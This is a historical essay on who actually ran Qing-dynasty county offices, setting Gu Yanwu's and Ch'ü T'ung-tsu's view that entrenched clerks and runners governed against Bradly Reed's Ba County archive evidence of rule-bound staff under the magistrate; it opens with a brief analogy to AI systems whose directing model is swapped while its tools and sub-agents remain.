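# Clerks, Runners and Private Secretaries under Rotating Qing Magistrates: Who Governed the County

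## The county office: a magistrate who moved on and a staff who stayed

Under the Qing (1644–1912), China's last imperial dynasty, the county was the lowest level of government to which Beijing sent an official. That official, the magistrate, came from another province and usually left within a few years, while the local men who wrote his documents, served his summonses and pressed residents for taxes stayed. Who governs an office when its head changes that often and its staff do not? The same question now comes up about AI systems, because a developer can replace the model that directs a system while keeping its stored notes, its tools and the agents under it.

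The magistrate lived and worked in the yamen, a walled compound with a front gate, a courtyard, a hall where he held court, offices, store rooms and cells. The word covers government offices of every rank, but here it means the county's. Chen (2024), in *Concretising the Legal Professional Community in Late Imperial China, c. 1700–1900*, uses the printed rosters of officials to count 1,294 counties in 1773, plus 154 departments, which were much the same kind of unit under another name. In 1850 the two together came to 1,449, one more than in 1773, although the population had roughly doubled. Liu and Zhang (2023), in *Merit-based Recruitment and Government Performance*, estimate that an average county in the eighteenth century held about 100,000 people.

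### The magistrate and his training

For those people the magistrate was tax collector, judge, relief officer and police chief at once. The central government set each county a nearly fixed land-tax target, and a shortfall blocked his promotion and was penalized according to its size. He kept the public granaries and handed out grain after floods and droughts. According to Campbell and Gao's *The Impact of Crises on the Careers of County Magistrates*, the rules treated a plague of locusts as evidence in itself that the magistrate had been negligent. He heard every kind of case, from boundary disputes to murder. Serious criminal cases had deadlines, and he faced punishment if the Ministry of Justice in Beijing reversed his judgment. He was also responsible for schools, dikes and public ceremonies, though his superiors checked on those less closely.

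Li Zan (里赞, 2009), in *司法或政务* ("Adjudication or Administration"), argues that judging was one part of running the county rather than a separate profession. On this account, the magistrate wanted to end a dispute quickly, in a way the parties would accept, and he drew on sentiment and common reason as well as the statutes. The state did not pick magistrates for their knowledge of law.

The Qing state chose most magistrates for their essays. About 70 percent of those in Liu and Zhang's eighteenth-century sample held one of the two higher degrees in the civil service examinations. Over three sessions, candidates wrote essays on the Confucian classics in a rigid prescribed form, then drafted official documents such as proclamations, then answered questions on policy. The exams tested reasoning, memory and formal prose, which a magistrate could use, but did not teach him to audit a tax register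 or match an offence to the right article of the penal code. The other 30 percent entered office through purchase, a recommendation from a high official, or a father's rank. Purchase grew when the state needed money. *Buying Office in Times of War*, a study of 17,701 personnel records, finds that the share of magistrates with purchased degrees nearly doubled between the late eighteenth century and the Taiping Rebellion of 1850–1864.

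Officials relied on other people partly because they lacked training, but also because there was too much paperwork for one person, however learned. Chen gives the case of Wu Tingdong, who worked at the Ministry of Justice from 1826 to 1852 and became known there as a legal expert. When he went out to the provinces as a prefect (the official one step above the magistrates), he still considered a hired legal adviser indispensable, even when the adviser's salary used up nearly all of Wu's savings.

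Officially, the Board of Personnel in Beijing filled about three-quarters of county posts by lottery. Each month it counted the vacancies, took the same number of men from a waiting list in a set order of qualifications, and had them draw lots for the counties. This was meant to stop powerful people from steering good posts to their friends, but it also produced some odd matches. *Political Geography of Empire* (Koss 2017) describes Ma Qipeng, a forty-year-old who drew the county of Juye, in Shandong, in 1800. He had no degree or experience, but had bought his eligibility and paid extra to shorten the wait. Provincial governors filled the remaining quarter of the posts, in the busier and more troublesome counties, mainly by transferring men who had served elsewhere.

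In practice, Koss finds, the lottery placed only about ten magistrates a month in 1750, at most a third of all appointments, and its share fell to 22 percent by 1800 and 18 percent by 1850. More and more men went instead to a provincial capital, ran whatever errands the governor gave them, and waited for him to propose them for a county. These men would at least know the province and the governor's circle before they took over a yamen.

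Liu and Zhang tried to measure whether it mattered who got the post. For 493 counties between 1736 and 1795, they compared each county's years under an examination graduate with its years under a man from one of the other routes. When disaster struck the region, a county under a graduate was 1.54 percentage points more likely to give relief, against a rate of 5.48 percent under the others. Graduates also did better at meeting the tax target, and their criminal cases closed about 0.6 months, or 5 percent, sooner.

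The comparison assumes that the lottery assigned the two kinds of magistrate to counties at random, but Koss's figures suggest that it placed only a minority of them. The finding probably still holds, because Liu and Zhang show that both kinds went to counties with similar populations, tax quotas and distances from the provincial capital. If it does, the magistrate had some effect on what the office did. But these are all matters that higher officials monitored and recorded, and nobody in Beijing recorded what clerks charged to copy out a complaint.

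### Avoidance and the length of a stay

*Bureaucracy from the Bottom Up* (Brown, 2025) describes the rule of avoidance, which barred centrally appointed officials from serving in their native provinces or close to home across a provincial border. The court feared that a magistrate among his own people would favour relatives and friends, or would build up a following. As a result, he arrived knowing very little about the county. He might not understand the dialect witnesses spoke in his courtroom, and he did not know which families owned what, or which lawsuits continued old feuds.

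Under the Qianlong emperor (1736–1795), a magistrate had to serve at least three years in a post before a transfer and five before a promotion, according to Zhang Zhenguo's reconstruction in *The System of Allowing Transfers Every Three Years* (2018). General histories often say that magistrates had a legal term of three or four years, but this rule set only a minimum. The court wanted to stop governors from shuffling their subordinates about, and to keep officials in place long enough to do some good. But the provinces kept asking for more men, and the court soon let governors put forward people who had not served the required years, as long as the governors explained why in a special memorial. In Zhang's judgment, this allowed governors to transfer officials as they pleased.

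So the length of magistrates' actual stays has to be worked out by counting appointments, not from the statute. The best-known older figure, an average of three and a half years, is an inference from John Watt's 1972 study of the district magistrate, which described the lottery as assigning 23 men a month to 944 counties. Koss points out that real stays were shorter, since illness, punishment and compulsory mourning for a parent ended many of them early.

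Liu and Zhang's data give a more direct estimate for the eighteenth century. They collected 9,984 appointments from 1736 to 1795 in 622 counties across eight provinces, from Shandong in the north to Guangdong in the south and Sichuan in the west. That works out at about 3.7 years per appointment. The average is about 3.9 years in the 493 counties under the lottery and about 3.2 in the 129 where governors had the choice, so the counties that the state considered hardest to run seem to have changed magistrates most often. All three figures are upper limits, because any appointment missing from the data makes the average stay look longer than it was. The names come from gazetteers, the official local histories, which could miss people such as a stand-in who held the seal for a few months.

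A magistrate new to a county might already have held the post elsewhere. Koss traced the careers of the 107 magistrates who held office in Shandong in 1800. Well over 60 percent of those in routine counties were first-timers, compared with only 20 percent in the counties of highest priority. One magistrate, Wang Daoheng, was seventy years old and had served in the province for forty-three years, in about a dozen counties. *Organizational Demography of the Qing Civil Service, 1830–1911* (Campbell and Gao 2023) finds a similar pattern across the whole body of about 13,000 officials in the nineteenth century. Most entrants did not last long, and exits were heaviest in the first year, but the officials in post at any given time were fairly experienced. Rotation left a man like Wang without local knowledge. He knew how a tax register worked, but he would have had to learn from somebody else which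 entries in a new county's register were false.

### Clerks, runners, servants and secretaries

The magistrate had a few fellow officials under him. Koss puts the average at 3.4 or more per county, but the number varied widely. At the end of the dynasty, only 5 percent of routine counties had an assistant magistrate, compared with 60 percent of those in the top class. He describes these subordinates as outsiders who also rotated, but more slowly, so they could brief a new magistrate on local intrigues. That description fits the assistant magistrates well but not the humbler posts that Brown studied, such as the officer who picked auspicious dates for ceremonies and supervised the county's fortune-tellers. Men in these posts were locals, exempt from the rule of avoidance. They drew no salary, and many stayed in office longer than the magistrate. In 1849, Nanbu County in Sichuan had twelve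 officials of all kinds, including the diviner.

Twelve people could not run a county, and most of the work fell to men who did not count as officials at all. The clerks (*shuli*) drafted, copied and filed. They sat in six main offices that matched the six ministries in Beijing:

- **Personnel** handled papers about officials, local degree-holders and the clerks' own appointments.
- **Revenue** kept the land and tax registers.
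- **Rites** dealt with schools, temples, ceremonies and the local stage of the examinations.
- **War** looked after the courier post, horses and militia.
- **Punishments** kept the files on crimes, inquests and prisoners.
- **Works** covered walls, roads, dikes and public buildings.

Many yamens added other offices, such as one that logged incoming and outgoing documents. The revenue and punishments offices matter most for the argument over who governed, because they held the tax registers and the criminal files.

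One squad of runners (*chaiyi*) attended the magistrate in court, kept order there and carried out beatings. Another guarded the jail, the treasury and the granary. A third went out to the villages to deliver summonses, make arrests and chase unpaid tax, and it was the part of the government that most country people met. The law put most runners in a degraded class beneath ordinary farmers.

Contemporaries spoke of a yamen staff of one or two hundred in a small county and a thousand or more in a large one. In the rich counties of the lower Yangzi, the entire staff, including secretaries and jailers, might come to some 500 for a population of 100,000 to 200,000. A staff report from 1901 survives for the Ba County yamen at Chongqing, in Sichuan. The legal quotas were far lower than these figures, typically a dozen or two clerks and several dozen runners. Most of the men working in a busy yamen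 therefore had no legal place in it, and the magistrate's superiors had no reliable list of them.

The clerks and runners also received almost no official pay. A runner's wage bought about one meal a day, and for most of the dynasty the clerks received no wage. The yamen ran on customary fees (*lougui*), which were set by local habit and had no basis in statute. A villager who brought a lawsuit paid to have his complaint written up and registered, and paid again when the runners set out with the summons. A taxpayer paid something for his receipt. Magistrates tolerated this as long as the sums stayed near the usual level, and they had little choice, since the state gave them no budget for staff. But customary limits were hard to enforce. Brown quotes a 1903 complaint about another part of this fee system, in which a vice-prefect in Sichuan reported that the officers in charge of diviners were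 extorting more than ten times the legal amount from them.

The magistrate brought personal servants (*changsui*) with him and posted them at the gate, beside the seal and among the clerks to keep watch. He also hired one or more private secretaries (*muyou*), trained specialists who took charge of his legal and tax business. Some historians, including Chen, call these secretaries legal advisers.

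| Group | Who took them on | Who paid them | Where they came from | When the magistrate left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | The magistrate in form, usually on the word of clerks already there | The public, through fees | The county | They stayed |
| Runners | The magistrate in form, usually on the word of senior runners | The public, through fees, plus a tiny wage | The county | They stayed |
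| Personal servants | The magistrate | The magistrate, plus a cut of fees | Outside, in his party | They went with him |
| Private secretaries | The magistrate, by private agreement | The magistrate, from his own pocket | Usually another province, very often Zhejiang | They found a new employer, or stayed on with his successor |

Secretaries and clerks both knew the work better than the magistrate did, but a clerk, unlike a secretary, stayed in one building with one set of files. He knew the county's land, families and bad debts, and very little of that knowledge would have been useful to him elsewhere.

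A secretary could use his training in any yamen, because the legal code and the forms that superior offices would accept were the same everywhere. He had usually learned them in two or three years as an apprentice to an older secretary. Chen prints a 1775 list of ten secretaries in the provincial and circuit offices of Gansu, in the far northwest. Six came from Zhejiang, on the east coast, and six had arrived that year. These offices were above the county level, and a new limit on secretaries' terms may have forced some of the changes. In Shandong in 1773, about half of the 199 secretaries then at work came from two neighbouring Zhejiang counties, Shanyin and Kuaiji, so a secretary from there who moved to another yamen could expect to find people from home.

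The Qianlong emperor saw a danger in this, and in 1772 he imposed rules on the magistrates' secretaries similar to those for the magistrates themselves. Secretaries could serve no more than five years in one yamen, and could not serve in their home province or within 500 *li* (about 250 kilometres) of it. Most magistrates stayed less than five years, so presumably some secretaries were outlasting their employers and staying on under the next magistrate. The court enforced the rules only from 1773 to 1775, then abolished them.

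## The view that clerks and runners governed and the magistrate signed

The Qing court moved its magistrates every few years, and for a short time it tried to move their secretaries as well, but the clerks stayed. Chinese writers had complained about this kind of arrangement for centuries. The best-known line comes from Ye Shi (1150–1223), an official and political thinker of the Song dynasty: 官無封建而吏有封建, "officials have no hereditary domains, but clerks do". *Fengjian*, translated here as "hereditary domains", was the ancient order in which a lord held territory from the king and left it to his son. The first emperor of Qin abolished it in 221 BC and put the provinces under officials he could appoint and remove. Ye complained that this had changed only the officials, and that clerks still held their posts much as lords had once held land.

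On this view, clerks and runners decided what the county government did, and the magistrate mostly signed what they put in front of him.

### Gu Yanwu's diagnosis and remedy

Gu Yanwu (1613–1682) quoted Ye's line with approval in the eighth of his nine essays on the county system. Gu was a scholar from Kunshan, near Suzhou, who lived through the Manchu conquest, refused to serve the new dynasty and spent much of his later life travelling in the north. In his account, clerks had entrenched themselves in the county offices, passing their places from father to son and from elder brother to younger. The most cunning rose to clerkships in higher offices, where they could obstruct the counties from above. If so, a magistrate needed clerks both to write his report and to get it accepted. Gu thought that high officials knew well how much harm this did but could not stop it.

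He was blunter in his collected notes, the *Record of Daily Learning*, where he wrote that officials had become an empty name and that clerks managed the state. In the same entry he gives the example of the Ming dynasty's Board of Revenue. The Ming did not let men from Suzhou, Songjiang or Zhejiang serve there, because those places paid so much tax that their natives had too much to gain by cheating. But the clerks in the Board's thirteen bureaus all came from Shaoxing, the Zhejiang prefecture that later supplied so many private secretaries. The officials above them moved on too often to notice.

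Gu blamed this partly on the growth of the rules. Each generation, he wrote, inherited regulations that no longer worked, did not dare to drop them, and added new ones to compensate. Officials left the paperwork to their clerks, who followed the old files and last year's practice. The Qing went on adding rules. Bai Hua (柏桦) notes in *明清州县衙门陋规的存留与裁革* ("The Survival and Abolition of Customary Fees in Ming and Qing County Yamens") that every government department had its own regulations and rewrote them every five, ten or twenty years. The National Library in Beijing alone holds seven or eight hundred sets. A contemporary whom Bai quotes complained that an official could easily follow the penal code but could never master all the rules for disciplining officials. He said those rules did nothing for good government and only made money for clerks.

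Gu also blamed the way the state chose and posted magistrates. He wrote that filling posts by lot was like covering a mirror and then looking for a reflection. A man might travel several thousand *li*, go into debt for the journey, and arrive in a place where he did not know the customs and could hardly understand the speech. Many such men left the administration to dishonest clerks. Gu preferred a Song edict of 1116 that posted new magistrates no more than 900 *li* (about 450 kilometres) away.

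His remedy was to make the magistrate a local man too. The state would choose magistrates from within 1,000 *li* of the county, raise their rank, and start them on three years' probation. A man who did well would be confirmed in the post, then receive an honorary title after three more years and a personal letter from the emperor after another three. After twelve years he would receive a higher salary and an appointment for life, and he would settle in the county for good. When he grew old or ill he could nominate a son, a younger brother or someone else, who would begin again on probation. He would choose most of his subordinate officers himself, from local people. A magistrate who harmed the people would be banished or put to death, depending on how badly he had harmed them, and one whose greed had ruined his office would be put to death.

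Gu argued that everybody cares more for their own family than for the emperor or the public, and that the state should make use of this. A magistrate who expected to pass his office to his son would look after the county's fields, granaries and walls as if they were his own. He would also know enough, and stay long enough, to control his clerks. Gu wanted to abolish the provincial offices as well, which would have removed much of the paperwork from which clerks made their living. He compared the existing system to a stable whose owner sends a servant to watch the groom, insists on deciding every small matter himself, and ends up with thin horses.

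A hereditary magistrate might become a worse tyrant than the clerks. Gu replied that one county was too small to rebel, since the prefect above it could raise troops from the neighbouring counties. He also thought that relatives and friends would trouble a magistrate less if they all lived in the same town. His evidence for this was thin. He pointed to the magistrates of Qufu, who were descendants of Confucius and had seldom been greedy or cruel, but Qufu was only one county and its magistrates came from an unusual family.

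These essays were part of a wider argument about imperial power. Yu Hongliang (鱼宏亮, 2018), in *明清之际封建与郡县之辨再探* ("The Debate over *Fengjian* and Counties in the Ming–Qing Transition"), explains that the county system had become so well established that writers could criticize the concentration of power at the top only by discussing *fengjian*. Gu thought that clerks were strong because emperors had distrusted their officials and restricted their authority. He thought better clerks would not have solved the problem, because a magistrate with no authority and no time would have depended on them just as much.

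Guo Songtao (1818–1891), who became China's first resident minister in London, repeated the complaint in a weaker form two centuries later: 本朝則與胥吏共天下, "this dynasty, for its part, shares the empire with its clerks". Unlike Gu's claim, this leaves the dynasty with some of the power. Guo was also talking about the whole empire, including the clerks of the ministries in Beijing, so his remark is only loose evidence about counties. He Gengsheng, a former magistrate, wrote that an official could not do without his clerks and runners for a single day or in a single matter. But he also thought a strict magistrate could make them obey as fingers obey an arm.

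### Ch'ü T'ung-tsu's account of the staff

*Local government in China under the Chʻing* (Chʻü 1962) gives the fullest modern version of the case, with separate chapters on the clerks and the runners. Chʻü worked largely from statutes, magistrates' handbooks and officials' essays, and explains why a magistrate who distrusted his clerks still had to rely on them.

He began with how clerks and runners got and kept their posts. The rules limited clerks to five years, after which they could take an examination for minor official rank, and runners to three. In practice, clerks passed their posts to relatives or sold them, and magistrates rarely enforced the limit on runners. A new magistrate therefore found a staff he had not chosen.

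Later evidence from Taiwan supports Ch'ü on this. In *古文書中的衙門組織* ("Yamen Organization in Old Documents"), Li Chaokai (李朝凱) studied eighteenth-century contracts and account books from Changhua county and nearby offices. Selling a clerkship for 80 taels (ounces of silver) or more could be punished by strangulation, but men still sold shares in clerkships by written contract. Six shareholders ran the revenue office of the Danshui subprefecture, and each took certain days of the month and certain districts. In the early 1760s one of them sold half of his share for 350 silver dollars, which valued the whole office at 4,200. The buyer and seller then drew lots to decide who would work the odd months and who the even ones.

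The shares could become very small. In 1790 a clerk in Changhua's punishments office, Su Fa, sold the right to handle the office's business on the thirteenth day of each odd-numbered month. The buyer paid 140 dollars for these six days a year, plus income from some household registers and from the seals of local headmen. An acting magistrate had created Su's own share in 1787 and given him an official licence for it, but Su divided the share and sold part of it privately. Li thinks a magistrate on a short posting was unlikely to have known exactly who was working in each office.

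Runners stayed on too. Yang Feng served the Changhua yamen from 1768 to 1781, apparently by changing his name. Another, Hong Yong, lost his post, got it back, and later moved to a different yamen, where he served until 1786. In the same period one of Changhua's magistrates, Cheng Lütai, stayed for just over two years.

Ch'ü next pointed out that magistrates and clerks had to follow precedents as well as statutes, and that the precedents lay in files the clerks had arranged and often copied themselves. A clerk who wanted a certain outcome could produce an old decision that supported it and withhold one that did not. Li found a list of case files among the papers of a Changhua family, and infers that clerks kept some of the records at home rather than in the yamen.

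The magistrate also could not easily bypass the clerks by asking residents directly. If he needed an interpreter for the local dialect, his own staff were the people most readily available.

Ch'ü's last point was that people regarded the customary fees as legitimate because clerks received no wage and still had to buy their own office supplies. The court had cut a county clerk's wage from 10.8 taels a year to 6 in 1652 and to nothing in 1662. In Taiwan, a full share in an unpaid job sold for 700 dollars, which suggests that the fees brought in a good deal of money from the public.

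Zhou Li'an's (周黎安, 2016) *行政发包的组织边界* ("The Organizational Boundaries of Administrative Subcontracting") describes this as outsourcing. As its finances tightened over the centuries, the imperial state stopped treating clerks as members of the government and treated them more like outside contractors. A contractor who lives on what he collects has reason to collect more, whatever his character. This explains the clerks' conduct better than the officials' usual claim that clerks were wicked.

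### The argument in four premises

Gu and Ch'ü wrote three centuries apart and for different purposes, but their reasoning comes down to much the same argument:

1. The staff outlast the head of the office.
2. The staff alone hold the information that he needs in order to govern.
3. The staff carry out every order that he gives.
4. The staff have interests of their own, which differ from his.

Therefore the staff, and not the head, decide what the office does.

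Historians can test all four premises against the records of particular yamens. Length of service is the easiest to check, because appointments and contracts have dates. Interests are the hardest, because historians have to infer what clerks wanted from how they earned their living and what they did. Zhou Xueguang (周雪光, 2016), in *从"官吏分途"到"层级分流"* ("From the Separation of Officials and Clerks to Stratified Mobility"), supports the claim about interests by arguing that officials and clerks had become separate interest groups because they had followed separate careers with different rewards for well over a thousand years. A magistrate hoped for promotion to a post elsewhere, whereas a clerk had few prospects outside his own yamen.

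The conclusion that the staff governed needs all four premises. If the clerks had wanted the same things as the magistrate, he could have relied on them completely and still got his way. With another source of information, he could have caught them cheating. With other people to carry out his orders, a clerk who knew everything could have misled him but not blocked him. And if the clerks had left when he did, the next magistrate's clerks would have been as new to the county as he was.

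Even then the argument has a gap, because a magistrate could dismiss his clerks and runners or have them beaten. Defenders of this view answer that he could not punish what he could not detect, and that any replacements would come from the same families. That answer depends heavily on the word "alone" in the second premise, because a magistrate with even one good informant of his own would have been in a much stronger position.

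Two of Li's cases from Changhua show how these premises worked in practice. In 1782 some villagers quarrelled with an indigenous man from the mountains over a barter, beat him, and handed him over to the Anli community, a settlement of indigenous people under Qing rule. Neither the acting magistrate, Shen Wenfeng, nor his private secretary dared to decide what to do, so they called in the head clerk of the punishments office and a senior runner. These two said that they did not know either, and Shen wrote no decision on the petition. Shen's request for their advice fits the claim that magistrates needed their clerks' knowledge of precedent, but he also asked his secretary, and the clerks did not take over when nobody knew a precedent.

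The other case involved a clerk plainly working for himself. In 1784 Ye Run, the head clerk of Changhua's revenue office, demanded more than 600 dollars from the headman of the Anli community during a government survey of land beyond the frontier. The headman appealed to the circuit intendant, an official well above the magistrate, who told Ye to stop. Ye then demanded more than 1,000 dollars to keep some of the community's land off the tax register, and the intendant ruled against him again. Next, Ye accused a member of the community of stirring up lawsuits, and the magistrate issued a warrant for the man. A subprefect had the case cancelled, but Ye got another order issued, and runners descended on the settlement before the subprefect cancelled that order too.

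Ye could evidently get the magistrate to issue a warrant for his own purposes, as Gu and Ch'ü would have predicted. But he does not seem to have got his money, because higher officials ruled against him each time. The Anli community was rich and organized, with people who could write petitions and knew where to send them, whereas a single farmer would probably have paid.

### Hostile witnesses

Most of the older evidence against clerks comes from officials and gentry, who despised them. Wu (2008), in *Subordinates and evildoers*, argues that Song scholar-officials had a political reason to disparage clerks. They claimed that only men who followed the ancient sage-kings were fit to rule, and portraying clerks as evildoers strengthened that claim. Ye Shi was one of these scholar-officials. *Gentlemen versus petty men*, another study of Song politics, finds that officials used "petty men" as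 a moral label for clerks, eunuchs and military officers, and also for fellow scholars they opposed, so a man given that label may have been a thief or only a rival.

Qing magistrates had a more practical reason to blame their staff, since they had to answer for missed tax targets and overturned judgments. They too lived on customary fees. Bai cites a saying that a magistrate who was neither greedy nor excessive could take in thirty thousand a year. Official ideals also encouraged magistrates to deny how much they relied on others. Fu Wei's (付伟) study of Qing local paperwork, *文以明道* ("Writing to Illuminate the Way"), shows that clerks and secretaries drafted and sent the documents but had no formal standing, because Confucian doctrine held that an official must do the job himself.

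Historians who relied on these writings tended to adopt their judgments. According to a review of Bradly Reed's *Talons and Teeth*, earlier scholars generally accepted the official view of clerks and runners as self-interested and disorganized, but Reed found orderly procedures in the county archives.

Defenders of this view usually reply that hostile witnesses can still be right, and that these ones agree across many provinces and several centuries. It seems unlikely that they all invented the same practices, but their agreement counts for less than the number of complaints suggests, because they were not independent. In the twelfth or thirteenth century, Ye described clerks holding their posts like hereditary domains. In the seventeenth, Gu, who had read Ye, described fathers handing posts to sons. Ch'ü found the same thing in Qing writings from many parts of China, but educated officials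 knew the same stock phrases about clerks.

Gu is a better witness than most, because he had no post to protect and did not blame only the clerks. He wrote that collectors added a surcharge to the land tax, supposedly to cover silver lost in melting. For every ten parts of tax due, officials took two or three extra and the clerks and runners another one or two, so a taxpayer might pay fifteen. By Gu's figures, the officials took more than the clerks and runners did, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the magistrate merely signed.

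The contracts from Taiwan are stronger evidence than any of the essays, because the clerks made them for their own use. When Su Fa sold his six days a year, he needed to describe exactly what the buyer was getting and had no reason to make clerks look bad. The contracts confirm Ye's main complaint, that clerks treated public posts as private property.

The Anli community's private account book records what people paid. The bookkeeper called the clerks *xianggong*, a respectful title also used for educated men, and entered fairly steady payments of one to four dollars for ordinary business. Payments of nine dollars or more were usually for something improper, such as escaping a court hearing. The hostile writers therefore seem to have been right that clerks took money to bend the rules, but they are a poor guide to how often it happened, since few people would have written an essay about a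 clerk who did ordinary work for the usual fee.

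## The view that clerks and runners were an orderly workforce under the magistrate's authority

Clerks who did ordinary work for the usual fee appear in the yamens' own files. The largest surviving set comes from the Ba County yamen at Chongqing, the main river port of the upper Yangzi. Adachi Keiji (足立啓二, 2011), in *一八〜一九世紀日中社会編成の構造比較* ("A Structural Comparison of Japanese and Chinese Society in the Eighteenth and Nineteenth Centuries"), puts the archive at 113,000 volumes, starting in the mid-eighteenth century, of which about 100,000 are court files. A complete file contains the complaint, the testimony, the parties' bonds accepting the outcome, and any contracts they submitted as evidence.

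The historian Bradly Reed based *Talons and Teeth* (2000) on this archive. He accepts that clerks and runners sometimes deserved their reputation, but he found that they followed rules, most of which they had made themselves. He calls them "illicit bureaucrats" because most of them held posts that the law did not recognize, yet did work that was essential to county government.

### Quarrels on paper

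Some of Reed's best evidence comes from petitions in which clerks and runners complained to the magistrate about each other. A retired official could denounce clerks in general in his memoirs, but a clerk who wanted the magistrate to act against a colleague had to say who had taken which case and why it should have gone to someone else. Such a complaint made sense only if the petitioner expected the magistrate to accept that there was a rule about who should get the case.

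The petitions are not honest testimony either. According to Yu Fuhai (余福海), who reviewed the Chinese translation of the book, Reed treats accusations of corruption as a tactic. Clerks and runners all lived mainly on fees that the law did not allow, so they could all accuse one another, and a magistrate who was supposed to uphold Confucian morals could hardly ignore the charge. The accused usually replied that they came from poor families and had served for many years. Clerks, who could write, also stressed their Confucian principles. Little of this is worth believing, but they seem to have had less reason to invent what they were fighting over, which was usually the right to handle a lawsuit.

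Reed reads the magistrates' own complaints with the same suspicion. A magistrate told his superiors that his staff were corrupt to make his own achievements look better, told residents to discourage them from suing, and told the staff themselves to make them work harder. If a runner clashed with a resident, the magistrate tended to presume the runner guilty, because a dissatisfied resident could easily appeal to the prefect's yamen, a short walk away.

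### Getting in and moving up

The Qing code set punishments for clerks who broke the law, but Reed found that it had no rules for how a county's clerks should organize themselves, so each office in the Ba County yamen made its own. These office rules (*fanggui*) covered who could sponsor a new man, how clerks ranked and moved up, and how the office disciplined its members and settled their disputes. Reed calls them an informal administrative law.

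A head clerk (*dianli*) ran each office. According to Adachi, the clerks below him were responsible for drafting documents and were blamed for any errors or omissions. The head clerk and senior clerks also recruited many others to work under them, often on the pretext that the recruits were learning to copy. A beginner therefore owed his place to other clerks. If he stayed long enough to be entered on the register, he needed the magistrate's approval, but by then he was already known to the other clerks, though probably not to the magistrate.

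By the Guangxu reign (1875–1908) the yamen had over 250 registered clerks. It sometimes cut their numbers, but Adachi notes that they soon recovered. In 1901 the Empress Dowager Cixi denounced clerks and runners and ordered every yamen to reduce their numbers. Zhang Duo, the magistrate of Ba County, had to report how many he had. Yan Xinyu (严新宇) and Cao Shuji (曹树基, 2017), in *乡保制与地方治理* ("The Headman System and Local Governance"), found that he sent the prefect two reports. The one meant for the court gave a total of 41 clerks and runners, including 13 head clerks. The other, for the prefect alone, was very detailed and had a completely different tone.

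Zhang evidently knew that he had far more staff than the law allowed, and he expected the prefect to help him hide it. This supports Reed's claim that the county government sheltered its illegal employees. It also counts against the idea that clerks hid everything from their magistrate, although Zhang presumably got his figures from the clerks.

Runners had their own ranks, from lead runners through ordinary ones to unregistered helpers. Their numbers are much less certain. Yu gives 5,000 to 6,000 for each of three squads in 1903. Liu Heng, magistrate from 1824 to 1827, found 7,000 unregistered runners when he arrived and cut them to 100, according to his biography in the county gazetteer. The county had about 386,000 people in 1824, so 7,000 would have been one resident in 55. Adachi thinks this figure is not greatly exaggerated, since more than a hundred runners once turned out to inspect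 a single irrigation weir. But such totals probably include anybody who sometimes helped a runner. Whatever the true figures, Liu's biographer thought it believable that a magistrate could dismiss nearly all of his irregular staff.

### The Jin family

In an appendix on the Jins of Ba County, Reed tests Ye Shi's complaint that clerks held their posts like hereditary domains. Jin Jingxiu was head clerk of the personnel office, which handled the papers on clerks' appointments, so few people in the yamen were better placed to find jobs for relatives. But Reed found that Jin never recruited a clerk from among his kin, and the man he recommended as his successor had a different surname.

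Reed concludes that money and alliances mattered more than kinship, although some Ba County clerks came from the same families. Merchants became clerks to raise their standing, and an ordinary man could get a good post if he had some money and somebody in the yamen trusted him. Local gentry also backed their own candidates for important clerkships and defended clerks whose rivals were trying to force them out.

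One head clerk's case cannot show how often posts passed from father to son, and Jin might have passed over his relatives because they were incompetent or he disliked them. The case does show that inheritance was not automatic, even where it would have been easy. It weakens Ye's phrase more than Ch'ü's argument, because Jin still recommended his successor. Whether the outgoing clerk proposed his son or his business ally made little difference to a newly arrived magistrate, since the staff had chosen the candidate either way.

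### Dividing the cases

Clerks and runners worked on lawsuits and on tasks that their superiors assigned. Lawsuits paid much better, so most quarrels were about who got them. The staff tried to prevent these quarrels by written agreement. In one agreement in Reed's appendices, clerks promised to support each other and set out how to distribute legal cases. In another, the district runners divided cases among themselves. A further appendix covers how jurisdiction over cases was divided.

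These divisions mattered because the punishments office did not handle every lawsuit. Adachi explains that each office handled disputes about the matters it looked after, so an office that gained a new subject also gained the lawsuits about it. An office's subjects often had little to do with its name. The rites office had 68 of the county's 151 licences for commercial brokers and the works office had 82, even though the licences brought in tax and would seem to belong with the revenue office. The rites office also supervised pawnshops, while the works office had the porters and the sugar and cotton trades. Village headmen, whose original duty was moral instruction, came under punishments instead of rites.

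Adachi suspects that the offices' income had a lot to do with this, and his view of the staff is less flattering than Reed's. He describes clerks and runners dividing public functions among themselves for profit, with much overlap and confusion. Runners were supposed to be split into attendants, rural runners and police, but they often fought over whose job something was. The two accounts are compatible, since men with such vague official duties would have had good reason to write agreements. An agreement could also keep order among its signers without benefiting the public. Reed argues that the fees the staff charged for lawsuits also followed set rates, and that part of the money went toward running the yamen.

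Reed's central claim is that the system was illegal but regular. Its procedures often broke the law, yet people knew them and could complain when somebody ignored them. A clerk cheated by his colleagues could not rely on the statutes, because their agreement divided income he had no legal right to. He could only ask the magistrate to treat the agreement as binding.

### The magistrate as referee

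People outside the yamen also wanted this sort of recognition, which was worth money to a trade as well as to a clerk. In 1842 the magistrate in Chongqing heard a dispute over the rules of the city's button makers. He ruled that only trades that performed services for the government could keep outsiders out of their business, and that other trades had no right to make rules and corner the market.

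In return, the magistrate got information. The staff had factions and patrons, and a man who had lost a case to a rival had good reason to tell the magistrate what the rival was doing. A newcomer who could not understand the local dialect could still learn a good deal by letting two clerks accuse each other in writing. He could then decide which of them kept the business, or his job. This weakens the last section's argument that the staff governed, which depended on their being the magistrate's only source of information and on their having interests opposed to his.

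This may not amount to control, because the magistrate decided only the disputes that people brought to him. If an office settled a quarrel under its own rules, he might never hear of it, so he learned less when those agreements worked well. His decisions also dealt with how to share out the lawsuits, not with whether clerks should be living on them. To settle such a dispute he would need to know what the office had done before, and the clerks kept those papers too. He could reject a man whom the clerks had sponsored, but the replacement was likely to be someone else they had sponsored.

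The staff also needed the current magistrate's recognition, but they did not depend on any one magistrate's goodwill. If one refused to support an arrangement, they could wait a few years and try his successor.

The magistrate was also not the only authority in Chongqing. Adachi describes a quarrel in 1806 among the boatmen who carried firewood to three of the city's gates. Since 1798 their headman had held his licence from the garrison, in return for services to its gunpowder works. When he died, the boatmen asked the garrison to appoint his son, but a rival got himself named instead. The boatmen then told the county magistrate that they had no licence from his yamen and owed it no services. A clerk could not have turned to the garrison as easily as the boatmen did. But a magistrate who used official recognition to control people had to compete with other authorities, and clerks could look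 for support among the gentry.

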